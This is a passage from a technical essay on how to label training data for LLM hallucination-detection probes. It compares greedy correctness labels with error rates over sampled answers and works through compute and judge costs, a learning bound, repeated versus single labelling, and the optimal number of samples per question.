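Averaging the probe's estimates over 20 answers hardly changed the AUROC. It improved calibration more, particularly for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, whose calibration error on the other datasets fell from 0.140 to 0.089. Miftakhova and Zaytsev compare their labels by AUROC, which does not measure calibration. For an operator who reads the detector's output as a probability, the error rate's advantage over the greedy correctness label could therefore be larger than one would expect from a difference of 2 or 3 points in AUROC.

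In Xi and colleagues' experiments, drawing even more answers would probably not make the share of correct answers the better training label. On MMLU, that share had a typical error of only 0.066 as an estimate of each training question's success rate, compared with 0.255 for the probe's label. The model trained on the probe's label still had the lower calibration error, at 0.023 against 0.109.

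## What does each label cost, and when is it worth paying for more samples?

Sampling ten answers per question takes ten generations and ten checks instead of one of each, but the total work need not grow tenfold. The table shows the work for the 8,456 SQuAD questions on which Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained their probes.

| Label | Answers generated | Texts embedded | Correctness checks |
|---|---|---|---|
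| Semantic dissimilarity of the greedy answer | 8,456 | 16,912 | 0 |
| Greedy correctness label | 8,456 | 0 | 8,456 |
| Mean semantic dissimilarity, N = 10 | 84,560 | 93,016 | 0 |
| Error rate, N = 10 | 84,560 | 0 | 84,560 |

The embedding counts include each gold answer once. Reimers and Gurevych report embedding roughly 10,000 sentences in 5 seconds. At that speed, even 93,016 short texts would take less than a minute. A larger encoder would take longer, but embedding would still be a small part of the total computing time.

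Checking correctness by searching the response for the gold answer takes almost no computation, less than an embedding. Similarity therefore saves much money only when it replaces an LLM judge. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's check starts with a search for the gold answer and needs a similarity model only for some of the answers that fail, so the zeros in the table are slightly too low for their method. Identical answers can share one check, so if ten answers to the Australian question name three cities, three checks are enough.

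Sampling ten answers takes less computation if the model processes their shared prompt once and reuses the stored result. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, an answer has 5, and computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. One answer then takes 205 units and ten take 250, only 22% more. Without sharing, ten would take 2,050. Sharing hardly helps with a reasoning model that writes 2,000 tokens per answer, because ten answers still take 20,200 units, compared with 2,200 for one. Generating the ten answers as a batch saves time in both cases, because the chip loads the model's weights once per step for all ten.

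### What a hosted model charges

Probes need a model's internal activations, so researchers usually generate the answers on their own machines, but they may still pay for a hosted model to judge them. Anthropic, for example, lists Claude Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with both prices halved for batch processing, which returns results later.

If each check has 300 input tokens and the judge replies with 10, a check costs $0.00175 at batch prices, or about $15 for 8,456 greedy answers and $148 for 84,560 sampled ones. If the judge reasons first and writes 500 tokens, the totals rise to about $118 and $1,184. Smaller models cost less. The cache prices below imply an input price of $2 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a fifth of the price for Mythos 5.1.

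A researcher who tests a detector on a hosted model's own answers can also save money by caching the prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, storing a prompt for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.05 times that price for Sonnet 5.5. The input for ten answers to one prompt then costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.7 times as much as for a single request, instead of 10 times. Short prompts may not qualify, because *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a minimum of 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and many SQuAD prompts contain only one paragraph.

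### What the learning bound says

Miftakhova and Zaytsev's bound limits how much worse the trained probe's expected loss can be than that of the best probe in a set F of candidates. With m questions and N sampled answers to each, it reads

excess loss ≤ 2G + 2 log((1 − ε)/ε) × √(log(2|F|/δ) / (2mN))

- **G** is the error from having only m questions. It is the largest gap, over all candidate probes, between the average loss on the training questions and the expected loss on new ones, with the true risk p as the label in both.
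- **log((1 − ε)/ε)** limits how much a label's error can change the loss. The theorem assumes that every probe's output lies between ε and 1 − ε. If the output is p̂ and the label is off by e, the loss is off by e × log((1 − p̂)/p̂).
- **log(2|F|/δ)** grows with the number of candidate probes, because a larger set is more likely to contain one that fits the noise. The bound can fail with probability δ.
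- **mN** is the total number of sampled answers, so the noise term shrinks equally whether the answers come from new questions or old ones.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev leave G as it stands, but Hoeffding's inequality, which they use for the noise term, also limits G. The result has the same form as the noise term without its factor of 2, and with m in place of mN. Apart from a small adjustment to δ, the whole bound is then proportional to

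(1 + 1/√N) / √m

If the number of generations is fixed at B = mN and new questions take no effort to obtain, the expression becomes (√N + 1)/√B, which is smallest at N = 1. Ten answers to each question give 4.16/√B, while one random answer to each of ten times as many questions gives 2/√B. This conclusion is not in the paper.

SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions, but Miftakhova and Zaytsev used only the 10,570 in its validation split, partly because sampling answers for the full dataset would have taken a lot of compute. With the same 84,560 generations, they could have labelled 84,560 different questions from one answer each, though the model would have had to process more prompts.

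The bound is too loose to predict the size of the benefit. For a probe with 8,000 weights of 16 bits each and ε = 0.01, the noise term alone is about 6.7, while a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. More questions are also better in exact calculations of other quantities. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) describes a method for comparing models by their responses, and its estimate has the lowest variance with one response per prompt when prompts are free.

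Generating one greedy answer per question takes as much compute as sampling one random answer, but the bound does not cover greedy labels because their errors do not necessarily average out as questions are added. With enough questions, the probe learns to predict greedy failures very accurately, which is useful only if the researcher wants to predict greedy failures.

### Is one label on more items always better?

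In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a similar result for testing which of two classifiers is more accurate. A researcher with a fixed number of noisy right-or-wrong labels can label many items once, or label fewer items several times and take a majority vote for each. If the number of labels is large enough, labelling each item once gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. A numerical search over more than four billion settings found no exception for small numbers of labels either.

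When comparing two classifiers, labelling three times as many items once each helps more than labelling each item three times and taking the majority. If each label is correct with probability q, the better classifier's expected lead is proportional to 2q − 1. With q = 0.8, a majority of three is correct 89.6% of the time, so voting increases the lead by a factor of 0.792/0.6 = 1.32. Labelling three times as many items improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √3, or about 1.73, while the gain from voting is at most 1.5 for any q.

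To apply this to hallucinations, let two detectors predict whether most of the model's answers to a question are wrong. The verdict on one sampled answer is then a noisy vote on the truth. The theorem covers accuracy and not AUROC, and Dorner and Hardt list exceptions:

- The researcher needs the classifier's exact accuracy. With q = 0.8, a perfect classifier would score only 80% against single labels.
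- New items are expensive.
- The label errors favour the worse classifier. More items then make the wrong choice more certain. Similarity labels can cause this, because they reward detectors that merely react to answer length.

Evidence is mixed on whether several labels per item train a better model than single labels on more items. In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) trained decision trees on eight datasets with simulated labelling errors. When labels were 60% accurate and a new item cost three times as much as a label, a majority vote of five labels beat single labels on seven datasets and tied on the eighth. Using the vote proportions as soft labels did better than majority voting on all eight. On one dataset, ten labels per item did better even when new items were free. But when labels were 80% accurate and there were only 50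 items to relabel, single labels on new items did better.

In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained neural networks to judge which of two poker hands was stronger. They produced each label by dealing the remaining cards at random, which is similar to sampling an answer from a model. Networks trained on one deal per example learned faster at first but reached a lower peak accuracy. On images of handwritten digits with artificial label noise, relabelling helped more as the noise increased.

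A flexible learner can memorise wrong labels, which may explain these results and could also affect hallucination probes. However, Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study in which fine-tuned language models did better with more examples and one label each when the noise was realistic. Miftakhova and Zaytsev compared three, five and ten samples but kept the number of questions fixed, so their comparison cannot settle whether more samples or more questions would work better for hallucinations.

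Researchers who collect several verdicts should keep the error rate instead of reducing it to a majority verdict. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves that, for logistic models that fit the data, training on the majority vote of m labels increases the variance of the estimated direction by a factor that grows as √m, compared with training on every label separately. Training on the error rate is equivalent to training on every verdict, so it avoids the extra variance.

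### How many samples are best when questions cost money?

Each question usually has a fixed cost, because someone may have to write it and verify the gold answer, and the model has to read the prompt. Let c₀ be this cost and c₁ the cost of sampling and checking one answer. The total cost for m questions with N sampled answers each is m(c₀ + c₁N).

Suppose the goal is to estimate the model's average error rate. Let V be the variance of p between questions and W the average of p(1 − p), the sampling variance within a question. The variance of the estimate is (V + W/N)/m. For a fixed budget, the best N minimises the product

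(V + W/N)(c₀ + c₁N) = Vc₀ + Wc₁ + Vc₁N + Wc₀/N

Only the last two terms depend on N. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

N = √((c₀/c₁) × (W/V))

Survey researchers have long used this formula. In *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006), villages or city districts take the place of questions, and interviews take the place of answers. More interviews per place are worthwhile when travel is expensive or when people in the same place differ widely. If the formula gives less than 1, the lecture notes *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) advise taking one interview per place.

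V and W vary between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' standard errors for Llama 3.1 8B give a W/V of about 0.35 on MMLU-Pro and 1.8 on MuSR. If question-level accuracies follow the Beta distribution that Wang found to fit them, V and W are equal and the formula reduces to √(c₀/c₁). The table gives the best N before rounding.

| c₀/c₁ | W/V = 0.35 | W/V = 1 | W/V = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
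| 10 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 13.4 |

With the earlier 200-token prompt, 5-token answers and a string check that takes negligible compute, reading the prompt takes 40 times as much compute as writing an answer, so the best N is about 6 when W/V = 1. Using a somewhat different N makes little difference. For the same compute budget, the standard error is 1% higher with ten answers than with the best N, but 24% higher with one.

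If a judge costs 1.4 cents per answer and the questions come free from an existing dataset, c₀/c₁ is close to 0 and one answer per question is best. If each new question costs $1.40 to write and verify, c₀/c₁ is 100 and N = 10 answers per question is best.

Apart from rounding, the formula is exact for estimating an average, but it is only a guide for training, where the probe must learn how risk differs between questions. Minimising the learning bound under the same costs gives N = (c₀/c₁)^(2/3), or about 12 for a ratio of 40. This bound is very loose, but both formulas give one sample per question when questions are free and more as questions become expensive.

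A benchmark can also run out of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes a test with 200 MMLU questions, where differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, and then the error stopped falling. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives a matching formula for a fixed benchmark, in which the variance from the choice of questions reaches zero once the sample includes them all. After that, only repeated calls can help.

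### Choosing a label for the purpose

When you test a detector on given answers, each label should describe the answer the detector scored. One check per answer is enough, so any spare money should go to a better judge or human labels rather than more samples.

A detector that acts before a sampling model answers has to predict p, so the error rate across sampled answers is a suitable training label. If gold-labelled questions are plentiful, labelling one randomly sampled answer to each of many questions is a serious alternative, but it needs a direct test.

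**If the served model will decode greedily**, the greedy correctness label is the target. The researcher should generate the answers with the same hardware and software that will serve the model, because changing either can change greedy answers. The error rate may still be worth trying as a training label, since Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probes did better with it on a test that probably used greedy answers.

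A researcher who wants a rough list of the hard questions in a large dataset can generate one greedy answer to each question and search it for the gold answer. A judge then needs to check only the answers that fail this search. If 70% pass, the judge has 70% fewer answers to check, but wrong answers that mention the gold answer also pass. Semantic dissimilarity is less suitable because it takes more compute than the string search and is a poor guide to correctness.

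### Spending extra samples on uncertain questions

A mixed scheme gives every question a few samples, then uses the rest on questions whose verdicts vary. *Position* (2025) proposes this for benchmarks, using Neyman allocation, which gives each question samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. For right-or-wrong verdicts, that is √(p(1 − p)). The Australian question, with a standard deviation of 0.49, would get about five times as many samples as a question with p = 0.99, whose standard deviation is 0.10.

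If two thirds of the questions always get the same verdict and the rest have p = 0.5, ideal allocation needs only a third as many samples as an even split to estimate the average risk across all the questions equally well. In practice, the researcher has to use some samples to find out which questions vary.

Related tasks provide some evidence for varying the number of samples per item. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, repeatedly asked a judge to score responses and sent more queries to those with variable scores. On two datasets, the largest error was significantly smaller than with an even split of the same budget. In simulations reported in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), labelling stopped once an image's label was certain enough, so the same budget covered about 23% to 50% more images. None of these experiments trained a hallucination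 detector.

A simple version of the scheme can miss risky questions. If p = 0.1, two samples are both right 81% of the time, and the estimated standard deviation is then zero. Ipeirotis and colleagues found a similar problem when they collected new labels for the items whose existing labels were most mixed. Items whose first few labels agreed but were wrong got no more labels, and in the long run the method did worse than spreading labels evenly. A Bayesian estimate of uncertainty worked better, because it treats three matching labels as weaker evidence than ten.

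Stopping early also biases the error rate. Suppose the researcher draws two answers, stops if their verdicts agree, and otherwise draws eight more and averages all ten. For p = 0.9, the expected label is

0.81 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.18 × (1 + 8 × 0.9)/10 ≈ 0.96

The label is too high because a question whose first two answers are both wrong keeps a label of 1. The researcher can avoid this by drawing at least one new answer to every question in the second round and combining the two rounds' averages with weights fixed in advance. Each average has expected value p, so the combined label does too.

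Another option is to choose the questions before sampling, using the spread of probabilities over the answer's first token, which Gabriel and Wang found helps predict errors. The model computes this spread while processing the prompt, so it adds almost no computation. Choosing questions this way does not bias the error rate, because the spread does not depend on the sampled verdicts.
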